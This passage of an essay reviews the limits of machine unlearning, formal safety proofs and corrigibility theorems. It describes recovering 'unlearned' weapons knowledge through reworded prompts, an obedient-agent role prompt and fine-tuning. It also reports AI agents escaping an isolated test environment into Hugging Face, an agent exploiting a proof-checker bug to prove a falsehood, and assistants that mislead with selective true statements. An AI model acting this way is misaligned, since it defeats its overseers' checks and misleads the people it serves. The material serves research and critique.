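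A dishonest company can exploit this by *forging* its training log, which lists every saved version of the model and the batch of data used to produce the next one. The company leaves the model unchanged, but in the log it replaces each batch that contains the deleted record with a batch from the rest of its data that would have caused almost the same update. An inspector who recomputes each step will find that it leads to the next saved version, within a small tolerance, and that the record appears nowhere in the log.

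Many proposed methods aim only to bring a model's weights close to weights that retraining could have produced. By that standard, the company in this example has succeeded without doing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, so an auditor has to check the procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues' definition already concerns a procedure, since it compares the probabilities of many possible models. But a customer sees only one model and can't infer those probabilities from it, just as nobody can tell from a single roll whether a die is loaded.

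The two papers also have different threat models. Bourtoule and colleagues assumed an honest company that wants to honour the request efficiently, whereas Thudi and colleagues assumed one that wants to avoid it.

Forging is harder than the first results suggested. Recomputing an honest log also produces small errors, because different hardware adds numbers in different orders and rounds them differently. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these errors and found that the errors in forged logs were often orders of magnitude larger. An inspector who tolerates only ordinary rounding errors would therefore catch the existing attacks. Better attacks may be possible, though Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a perfect forgery made of valid images is computationally infeasible.

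*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) calculates how rare usable forgeries are. As the tolerance t decreases, the volume of data points that can stand in for a given record shrinks at least as fast as t^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is the number of directions in which changing the point barely affects its gradient. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance shrinks this bound by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. An honest company would therefore almost never hit on such a point by chance. But a forger does not rely on chance, so the result matters mainly if forged points look odd enough for a statistical test to detect. Dixit and colleagues expect that they would.

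Both results help only an inspector who can see the training log and the data. Companies usually keep these secret, and the person who asked for the deletion has at most the finished model. One possible remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and adds defences against two known ways of forging. With a system like this, a company could prove that it had followed the right procedure, but the procedure may not remove the harm.

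### Deleted but guessable, kept but blocked

Suppose Tom once wrote on a patients' forum that he has epilepsy, and he asks an AI company to delete his posts. The company retrains its model without them, so retrain equivalence holds exactly. Someone then tells the model three things Tom has made public elsewhere: he sold his car last spring, he avoids concerts with flashing lights, and he takes a particular medicine. Using what it learned from other patients' posts, the model suggests that Tom has epilepsy.

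Now suppose the company keeps the old model and adds a filter that blocks any answer about Tom's health. The model still contains whatever it learned from his posts, so retrain equivalence fails. But as long as the filter works, users cannot get the diagnosis from the company's system. Retrain equivalence is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for keeping Tom's diagnosis from users.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call these two approaches *removal* and *suppression*. Removal takes data out of training, and suppression keeps certain content out of the outputs. They point out that most unlearning methods for generative AI suppress content, even though the word "unlearning" suggests removal.

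Suppression has its own weaknesses. To recognise answers about Tom, the filter may need to store the details he asked the company to delete. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Filters also miss rewordings, like those that let Copilot's users get around its block on copied code.

The better approach depends on the harm. If Tom minds that strangers can learn his diagnosis, a filter may help him more than retraining. If he objects to a company profiting from his posts without his consent, retraining ends that use but a filter does not, so retrain equivalence is a good surrogate for preventing this harm. Bogen and colleagues suggest that inferences about him might then be acceptable, if the company had proper consent for the data behind them.

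Even then, the company has to decide which data are Tom's. A friend may have quoted his post, or he may appear in the background of a stranger's photograph. Retrain equivalence holds for whatever records the company chooses to delete, just as a DP guarantee holds for whatever unit of privacy the developer chooses.

### What the law asks for

According to Bogen and colleagues, it is still an open question whether the right to erasure applies to trained models as well as to their training data. Researchers often assume that it does. If so, removing the information from the model would seem closer to what the right requires, and a method that only makes certain outputs less likely would probably not count as deletion.

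But European courts have also accepted suppression. In a 2019 case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to stop listing certain links when people in the EU searched for a person's name, and to prevent or at least seriously discourage them from reaching those links through such searches. It did not require Google to remove the links from its search engine worldwide, or necessarily to delete the underlying information. Retraining is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet a standard like this.

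Copyright law fits retrain equivalence even less well. In the United States, an output can infringe copyright if it is *substantially similar* to the creative expression in a protected work, and courts have no formula for deciding when it is. Bogen and colleagues' best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so it resembles a model retrained after a perfect deletion. But it still generates a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted for one, because the character appeared in people's personal photographs in the training data, some apparently taken at Disney World.

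A developer could try to prevent this by also deleting every photograph of a costume, toy or theme park. That might stop the infringing pictures, but it would also remove material for lawful ones, including many parodies and critical uses. No unlearning method can distinguish lawful pictures from infringing ones, and courts also find the distinction difficult.

Independent creation is a defence against a copyright claim, so a company accused of copying an artist's work might retrain its model without that work and show that the new model still produces similar pictures. Bogen and colleagues warn against this argument because the remaining data may contain other copies of the work, or pictures based on it, in which case the new model's pictures were not created independently.

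### Scoring the removal of dangerous knowledge

It is unclear what training data a developer would have to delete to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. A few documents are dangerous in themselves, but a model can also work out formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary chemistry course. Nobody would want to delete all of school chemistry. Without an agreed list of deletions, "a model that never saw the data" has no definite meaning. Retraining a large language model for every test would also cost far too much.

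Researchers therefore rely on benchmarks with two sets of questions. A *forget set* covers what the model should no longer know, and a *retain set* covers what it should still know. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues looked at 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models and found that 82% used this design. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers.

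TOFU tests the deletion of records. It fine-tunes a language model on 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors, 20 for each, and the task is to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere. Fine-tuning another copy on only the remaining authors, to serve as a reference, takes little compute. TOFU's main forgetting score compares the probabilities each model assigns to true and false answers, and uses a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model can be distinguished from the reference copy. This comes fairly close to testing retrain equivalence, though only through the benchmark's own questions.

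WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests the unlearning of dangerous knowledge. Its forget set consists of expert-level multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it has no reference model. A method scores well if the model's accuracy on the forget set falls towards 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, while its accuracy on general questions, including college biology and virology, stays high.

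Thaker and colleagues point out that if a retain question depends partly on the knowledge to be forgotten, successful forgetting should lower the score on it, but the benchmark counts that drop as damage. Developers can also look at the test questions while designing their methods, and may end up with a method that detects those questions instead of removing the knowledge.

Thaker and colleagues tested how much the scores depended on the exact questions by making small, harmless changes to them. They ruled out nonsense strings, translations and any attack that needs access to the model's internals. The most revealing changes connected the two sets, for instance by asking about something to forget and something to retain in a single query. Some changes brought back information the model had supposedly unlearned, and others made it fail on material it was supposed to keep. These failures can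 happen without an attacker, since ordinary users often ask about two things at once.

The WMDP paper warns that relying on WMDP alone may give "a false sense of model safety", but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that used no other test of forgetting.

### Getting the answers back

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two popular methods, LLMU and RMU, on two open models with seven to eight billion parameters. LLMU reverses ordinary training on the text to be forgotten, so that the model gives that text a lower probability, and is designed to keep the model's behaviour on other text unchanged. RMU changes the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. It pushes them towards a fixed random pattern when the text concerns the forbidden subject, and is designed to leave them unchanged otherwise.

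They then reworded the questions, translated them, or put five answered questions on another subject before them. In a separate test, they trained the unlearned models a little further on general web text. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions that Meta's Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

| Llama 3 8B | LLMU | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| After unlearning | 3.0 | 10.8 |
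| After unlearning, with the most effective change to the prompt | 37.4 | 21.3 |
| After unlearning and further training on web text | 72.7 | 72.0 |

Changing the prompt increased LLMU's accuracy more than twelvefold. The increase was even larger for the cybersecurity questions, from 1.0% to 17.8%. These ratios exaggerate the recovery because the starting scores were so low. The model regained about half of its original accuracy in biology and less than 40% in cybersecurity.

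The starting scores were also far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model was not even guessing. Doshi and Stickland separately report accuracy on the questions that the models answered, which lets us work out how often they answered. After LLMU, the Llama model answered only about 5% of the biology questions, but it got 59% of those right. When the questions were in Hindi, it answered about 77% and got 49% of those right. LLMU had mostly stopped the model from answering, and much of the knowledge was still there.

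The same calculation makes RMU look better. The best change to the prompt doubled its score, but mainly because the model answered 70% of the questions instead of 36%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 29.6% to 30.4%. Doshi and Stickland's statistical test indicated that these answers were not random, but they were only slightly better than guesses. RMU therefore gave real protection on this benchmark against someone who can only type questions.

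Further training on web text that was not about weapons removed that protection, and in most cases 100 steps were enough. The models are very unlikely to have learned so much expert biology from so little general text, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning in a form that ordinary questions did not elicit.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a cleaner test of whether unlearning removes information in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They split the facts that models had supposedly unlearned into two parts, chosen so that knowing one part would not help anyone guess the other. They then trained the models on the first part and tested them on the second. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning, whereas models that had lost the second part would have gained nothing from this training.

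Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts learned in a model's original training. TOFU adds its facts about fictional authors by fine-tuning, which gives it a proper reference model but may also make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for real people's data.

### Stronger audits

Researchers have responded partly by building better tests. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines three benchmarks with six unlearning methods and several ways of drawing out hidden knowledge. Some of these change the prompt, for example by telling the model to play an absolutely obedient agent. A new one works inside the model. The auditor adds random noise to the name of the subject the model was meant to forget, records how this changes the model's internal numbers, and adds the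 difference back in while the model answers.

One of the models they audited had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books. Its score for word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.973 before unlearning to 0.568 afterwards. The obedient-agent prompt raised the unlearned model's score to 0.779, and the new internal method raised it to 0.650, so the model evidently retained more information than its ordinary answers revealed.

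The sizes of these effects are less certain. The Harry Potter test had only 35 questions, and Chen and colleagues chose ones on which the original and unlearned models disagreed. In their tests on real celebrities, some models scored higher after unlearning than before, so the word-overlap score cannot be measuring forgetting alone. On several TOFU models, the audits raised the score by only a few hundredths. Without the score of a model that never learned about TOFU's fictional authors, we cannot tell whether the audits missed remaining knowledge or little remained.

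As with attacks on image classifiers, an audit that finds nothing shows only that the methods the auditors tried didn't work. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field up to mid-2026 and distinguished three levels of forgetting: a model may stop expressing some knowledge, hold it more weakly inside, or be equivalent to a model retrained without the data. None of the groups of methods they reviewed reached the third level. In their view, the common benchmarks measure the first level well but cannot certify removal against someone who tries to recover the knowledge.

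### Never learning it

The most direct answer to these attacks is to keep the dangerous text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities.

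Filtering the training data is like retraining without the data, except that it removes a subject instead of one person's data. It largely solves the problem that the recovery experiments exposed, because little of the knowledge is left in the weights to recover, so an attacker has to supply it. It does less to close the gap between retrain equivalence and preventing the harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot help with a model that people have already downloaded or a danger that nobody foresaw in time.

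Another approach starts from an existing model and uses *distillation*, in which a new model learns to imitate an older model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then trained a second model to copy the result. Because the unlearned model's outputs no longer show the unwanted knowledge, the copy has little opportunity to learn it. The copy can start as a damaged version of the unlearned model, with random noise added to its weights, rather than from scratch. More noise makes the knowledge harder to recover but requires more training to restore the model's other abilities.

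In tests on small models, which had to forget a language or a type of arithmetic, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It still takes far more computation than the quick edits people usually mean by unlearning. Like a model trained on filtered data, the copied model can also use whatever a user puts in the prompt.

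No method of removing information from a model can control what people do with its harmless answers. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but lacks one detail about a common chemical reaction. A model with only ordinary chemistry knowledge can supply that detail, and any model useful to chemists will contain such details.

### What unlearning is still good for

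Quick unlearning methods make the most sense when a company runs the model on its own computers and users can only send it text. RMU's results suggest that such a method can keep some knowledge from people who only reword their questions. The company can also add filters and watch for repeated attempts. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, the protection may disappear even when the customers' data are harmless. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model.

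The standard can also be lower when the harm is narrow. A publisher that objects to a chatbot reciting whole pages of a novel may be satisfied if the recitation stops, even if the model can still describe the plot. Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, such as removing the data it could identify and suppressing related outputs, rather than demand perfection. A company could meet that standard with an imperfect method, as long as it does not tell Tom that his information is gone from the model.

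## What is left unproved when an AI system is proved safe?

A proof can cover every input, unlike an audit of an unlearned model. Engineers rely on such proofs in parts of aviation and the railways, and some researchers want them for powerful AI systems.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the program controlling a lift never moves it with its doors open. The usual method is to find an *invariant*, a statement that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step the program can take, and rules out the accident. An example could be "the motor is off unless the door sensor reads 'closed'". The engineer checks each instruction once, and this finite proof covers every possible run, however long the lift operates and whichever buttons people press. But the proof doesn't show that the sensor is right, and the passengers' safety depends on that too.

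### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. It would have three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
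- The *verifier* checks the AI against the specification, within the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation.

Advocates of safety proofs argue that testing is not enough. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

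The proposal grades each part by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Specifications range from none to one that encodes everything humans might want in every context. A weak part limits the whole, so even a level-10 proof does not show that a system is safe in the real world if the proof relies on an unreliable simulator.

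Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^n in the real system. If ε is 0.001 and the proof covers 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%, even though the proof is correct.

They also acknowledge that specifications are hard to write. "Never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model, because the same advice can help one person and hurt another. A simpler stand-in for harm would be subject to Goodhart's law. They therefore suggest proving narrow properties first, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

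### Dickson's objections

One of the proposal's co-authors answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Many of the objections come from Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to models, not to the world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself and did not even rule out a faulty transistor stopping the computer. The reply is that a model can be inexact as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a model that correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees does not need to predict the exact temperature. The same reply applies to Dickson's complaint that nobody can fully measure the starting state of a complex system, since a loose bound needs less data than an exact forecast.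 A monitor can also compare predictions with events and switch to a cautious backup when they differ.

This is a good answer for systems that engineers understand well. However, the claim that the model errs on the safe side is a claim about the world, so the evidence for it has to come from measurement. And the monitor helps only if a problem appears in its data before the damage is done.

The dispute is clearest in the case of viruses. Dickson argues that predicting whether a DNA sequence is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. The reply proposes a much smaller calculation, which models how each protein the virus makes would interact with each protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any could help the virus enter. If none could, the virus cannot infect people. The check is manageable because it replaces "harmful" with "able to enter a human cell", so it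 would rule out some useful gene therapies and allow a virus that destroys wheat.

Dickson also says that advocates want failure rates of zero but could at best get rough guarantees over short periods. The reply is that a proof can establish an upper limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of overheating, and that short periods may be enough. A powerful AI could run a power plant if, at every step, a verifier showed that a simple backup controller could still bring the plant to safety after the next two steps. This works where a backup can reverse the trouble, but a backup can't retract a message that somebody has already read.

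Another disagreement is about whether AI will speed up the work in time. Dickson saw modelling and specification as a greater difficulty than proofs. The reply expresses hope that AI assistants will draft models for people to audit. AI has since become far better at proving theorems, but this doesn't settle the disagreement because both sides already expected AI to help with proofs.

Dickson's last question is how a buyer can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. The reply suggests cryptographic authentication, but acknowledges that the buyer must also be able to trust the hardware.

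The reply recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other areas with well-understood science. It does not recommend it for chatbots, the AI systems most people use, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

### What proofs have done for ordinary software

A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run. The core of the CompCert compiler comes with a proof that this translation preserves the program's meaning. Researchers tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs to expose compiler bugs, and found CompCert's verified core far more reliable than the other compilers.

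Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), however, found bugs in verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They traced the bugs to the specifications, the interfaces with unverified code, and the verification tools. The two findings are compatible, because a proof can remove errors from the code it covers while errors remain in its assumptions. Like the smart cards, some formally verified systems have been broken by attacks on the physical hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

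CompCert's designers also had an advantage that AI developers lack. They knew what they had to prove, because a published standard describes what programs in the C language should do.

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) identifies four places where risk remains after a verifier accepts a proof of safety. The table applies them to the lift.

| Where risk remains | What has to be true | How the lift could still hurt someone |
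|---|---|---|
| Verifier | It accepts only valid proofs | A bug in the proof checker lets a false proof through |
| Theory | Its axioms do not contradict each other | A contradiction makes every statement provable, including false ones |
| Mathematical definitions | The formal property means what people mean by "safe" | The specification forbids moving with open doors but lets them open onto an empty shaft |
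| Schema, which links the symbols to real things | The real system can do nothing that the model cannot | The sensor reads "closed" when the door has jammed open |

Even the first risk, an error in the proof checker, is real. Kang and Kim report that recent versions of the proof checker Lean fixed several errors in its core, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a falsehood. Everyone who uses the same checker and axioms shares the first two risks, so many people have a reason to look for errors, but somebody has to check the schema afresh for every system.

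In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from a tested, isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kang and Kim, the tests relied on a model of the environment that left out something the real environment could do, so even a valid proof about that model would not have prevented the escape.

### A proof that an AI will accept shutdown

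There is no standard for safe AI behaviour like the one for C, so researchers have to choose the mathematical definitions themselves. For example, in *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a system with a goal normally has a reason to resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that this broad idea also included not deceiving people, preserving safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and tending to repair them if they break.

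*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from a narrower list of five conditions. The AI must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not try to get the button pressed, ensure that any AI it creates also obeys shutdown commands, and otherwise do its job. Nayebi argues that no single reward can secure all five in general, and instead gives the AI five separate scores, ranked by priority.

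The basic theorem concerns a game with one round. An assistant has an action in mind. It can disable the off switch and act, turn itself off, or wait for a person to allow the action or switch it off. It can also send the person a message. It picks whatever gives the highest weighted total of these scores:

| What the score measures | Possible values | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or turning itself off | α₁ = 10 |
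| Access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works is unchanged, down to −1 | α₂ = 8 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | α₃ = 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if the prospects for a set of other goals are unchanged, down to −1 | α₄ = 5 |
| Usefulness at the task | from −B to B (here B = 1) | α₅ = 1 |

The weights must decrease down the table and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,  α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,  α₄ > (2B/c)α₅,

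where c is the smallest penalty that any impact can incur on the fourth score. The example weights satisfy all three conditions if c is 0.5.

If the assistant waits, the switch stays as it was, so the worst possible total is 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. If it does not wait, the best possible total is −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. Waiting therefore scores higher, whatever the assistant expects the person to do. Similar comparisons show that the assistant never says anything false and keeps its impact to a minimum. The argument is simple because the first score directly rewards waiting. It does not address how to train a real AI to have these scores.

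The second score conflicts with part of the original idea. It deducts points for any change in the probability that the switch works, so an assistant that repairs a broken switch loses as many points as one that breaks a working switch.

The third score requires statements to be true but doesn't require them to be complete. Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that a true message can omit crucial information. Once the assistant has satisfied the first four scores, it chooses among the remaining true messages according to how the person's likely reply will affect the task score. Suppose signing a contract with a supplier would raise the task score. The assistant can truthfully say that the supplier is the cheapest without mentioning that its last three deliveries were late.

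This selection would do little harm if the task score correctly measured what people want, because the assistant would seek approval only for actions worth approving. But people want an off switch mainly in case the score is wrong. If the score counts price and ignores late deliveries, the assistant will choose the true statement most likely to get the contract approved. The low-impact score may exclude some of these statements, depending on which other goals the designer includes. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of the work, adds that the design avoids true but misleading statements that affect access to the switch. This does not cover statements that persuade someone not to use a switch they can reach.

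Even full corrigibility does not ensure a good outcome, as Nayebi proves with a small example. If acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything, a perfectly corrigible assistant waits for permission, gets it, and produces the worse result. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi adds two assumptions. The first, called *Vigilance*, is that the person switches the assistant off whenever acting has a lower expected value than shutdown, given what they have seen and been told. The second is that shutdown has an expected value of at least zero. Together, these assumptions guarantee that the outcome also has an expected value of at least zero.

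Much of the safety therefore depends on the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes an earlier proposal by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt that requires the person to be kept informed enough to request shutdown when it would help. Nayebi's theorem assumes that the person will make the right decision. The theorem also measures benefit by the task score, so its "benefit" doesn't account for late deliveries if the score leaves them out.

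### Training errors and longer tasks

Nayebi extends the result to scores that an AI has learned imperfectly. The paper's abstract describes the allowed error as an average, but the theorem limits the largest error over all possible histories, which is much harder to establish. A learned score can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few unusual situations, and an AI that searches for high scores is likely to find those situations.

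In tasks with many rounds, an assistant might also break a rule now to score better later. To limit this incentive, the proof multiplies rewards t rounds ahead by γ^t, where γ is less than 1. It requires three safety margins each to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible size of one round's total. The third margin is at most α₄, and M is more than 4α₄ because the three weights above α₄ are all larger. The requirement can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ must be below one ninth, whereas Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to one third at best. An assistant with γ below one ninth gives a result two rounds away less than 1/81 of the importance of an immediate one. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but shrinking them all in proportion would not help, since both sides of the requirement would shrink by the same factor.

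A reader of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* raised a related objection, that strict priorities need a short-sighted agent. Nayebi answered that the safety scores test only one step at a time. The reader accepted this but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that was short-sighted in the right way.

The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is even weaker. Its condition holds only if the expected task score is at its maximum in every round without a safety failure, and even then it allows no training error. The theorem may limit disobedience in a real system, but it does not establish that people benefit.

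*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) also reports a case in which an agent provably meets the five conditions for corrigibility and a sixth, yet is less corrigible than one would ideally like.

### Where the data about harm come from

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to work without a hand-written safety specification. The system considers many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It updates the probability of each theory as data arrive, and blocks the action if the probability of harm is above a fixed limit under any theory that is still plausible.

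To decide which theories are plausible, the system ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory is among the candidates and started with probability p. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system never discards the true theory. As long as the system keeps the true theory, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories it keeps.

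The guarantee can make a system very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten options and "exploded" if its reward passed a threshold. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, but the system blocked almost every action when α was near zero. Explosions were frequent when α was near one. At values in between, the system did about as well as one that averaged the theories' estimates, which has no such guarantee.

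The theorem also assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. A commentary, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that checking this assumption is as hard as the safety problem, and that the guarantee has no fallback if the assumption fails. The second claim goes slightly too far, because Bengio and colleagues sketch a version for independent data in which belief settles on the candidates closest to the truth. But a theory can be close to the truth overall and still underestimate a rare harm.

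The theorem represents harm as a yes-or-no variable, H. In the experiment, the researchers could define harm as a reward above the threshold. For real systems, they leave the process that would produce data about harm to future work, and they list turning a safety rule in ordinary language into a variable like H as an open problem.

The records could also mislead the system. Suppose a hospital's AI learns about harm from incident reports, and it considers two theories of when the harm variable H is 1: when a patient is hurt, or when somebody files a report. As long as staff report every injury, the data cannot distinguish the two. Once an injury goes unreported, the second theory fits the data better, and the system may eventually discard the first.

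Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could avoid tampering with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm. That would not help if nurses had never reported a certain kind of injury. The hospital would then have a valid limit on the probability of a report, but not on the probability of the injury itself.

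## Why do fields keep optimising a definition whose limits are known?

Researchers usually know about gaps like the one between injuries and injury reports. Dwork and Roth's textbook explains which harms differential privacy permits. Goodfellow told an audience in 2018 that the norm ball was a toy game, yet researchers kept building defences for it. So ignorance can explain only part of why fields keep optimising these definitions. Convenience, credit, habits of thought and outside demand may explain the rest, though the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

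### Problems that are ready to work on

A fixed definition makes a paper much easier to write and to judge. A researcher with a new defence for image classifiers can run RobustBench's four attacks and report one number, which a reviewer can immediately compare with the previous best. Studying how people get banned photographs past a real filter is harder, because the researcher must first get access to the filter and then persuade reviewers that the results apply elsewhere. This may be why Gilmer and colleagues found so many papers about the same unrealistic attacker.

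Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, describes often meeting researchers who seemed not to know why they were studying their topic. He thinks the real reason was often that "they can do it, it gets published", and that others had done it before. This is his impression from conversations, not a survey finding.

Cryptographers may even judge a definition by how much work it leads to. Rogaway argues in his earlier essay on constructing definitions that this is the best test, provided the work is interesting. One of his examples is the zero-knowledge proof, which had inspired more than 17,000 articles by 2012 but, in his view, had hardly affected practice. By this test, a definition can succeed without preventing any harm. A large literature is not evidence that practical uses will follow, though they may. Researchers have since proposed using zero-knowledge proofs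 to check whether a company really unlearned a record.

Working within a definition can also stop people from asking the questions that would expose its limits. Early cryptographic definitions were *asymptotic*, meaning that they describe only what happens as keys get longer. A scheme can meet such a definition even if an attacker can break it in 2^(n/1000) steps, where n is the key length in bits. With a 1,000-bit key, that is two steps. According to Rogaway, theorists using these definitions took little interest in efficiency, and they and the engineers building real systems tended to ignore each other. When he and Mihir Bellare promoted definitions that give concrete numbers, researchers began to ask questions that the older definitions had hidden.

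### Credit for theorems

Proving a theorem about an existing definition may also do more for a career than proposing a better definition. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis describes an unwritten code among mathematicians under which definitions earn "zero points" and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. His main evidence is his own career. He put what he considers his most innovative work, a set of definitions, in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. He then used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture in another paper, which made his reputation.

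The code has exceptions. A mathematics professor who commented on the essay did not recognise it among colleagues, and Bessis's preprint was still cited dozens of times. Silvio Micali received the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, largely for work that began with the definition of secure encryption he and Goldwasser published thirty years earlier. But researchers usually get this kind of credit for a definition only after other people have proved many theorems about it, so a doctoral student who needs publications within a few years takes a large risk by proposing one.

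Rogaway's 2015 essay suggests that a field's tastes also affect which harms its members try to define. In 1981 David Chaum proposed a way to hide who is emailing whom, and a year later Goldwasser and Micali published their definition. By October 2015, Chaum's paper had 4,481 citations and theirs had 3,818. Rogaway compared the ten most-cited papers that cite each one and found that the two lists had no conference or journal in common. Nearly all the papers on Goldwasser and Micali's list had appeared at leading conferences on cryptography, theory and computer security, while none on Chaum's list had appeared at a venue focused on cryptography.

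Rogaway rejects the explanation that theorists neglected Chaum's problem because it was too vague. Researchers did eventually define security for Chaum's method, although not until 2003. Theorists had also quickly taken up secure multiparty computation, in which several people compute a joint result without showing one another their data, even though it is harder to formalise and became respectable before it had definitions or proofs. He thinks the framing mattered more, since papers that follow Goldwasser and Micali present technical questions, while those that follow Chaum start from a social need. The sample of twenty papers is small, and Rogaway says framing is not the only answer. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that researchers neglect a harm only when they cannot define it.

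### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Incentives can explain why people keep using a definition they know to be flawed, but some seem to forget the flaw. Accounting researchers call this *surrogation*. For example, a manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction may start to treat the survey score as if it were satisfaction.

In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, compared people paid on one measure of a strategic goal with people paid on several. Those paid on one measure were more likely to act as though the measure were the goal, a tendency called surrogation. Choi and colleagues had predicted this from a psychological theory that people who face a hard question answer an easier one instead. A follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that people who had helped select the strategy were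 less prone to surrogation.

Measures may also be easier to think about because they are more concrete. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* compared people's brain activity when they considered phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active for the measures.

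These experiments studied business decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about scientists. But a field that ranks papers by one benchmark score resembles the condition in which people were paid on a single measure, and most researchers inherit their definition instead of choosing it. The unlearning papers that relied on WMDP alone, despite its makers' warning, fit this pattern. Running one benchmark is also less work than running three, though, so we can't tell from this case whether researchers forgot the benchmark's limits or used it alone for convenience.

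### Buyers, regulators and funders

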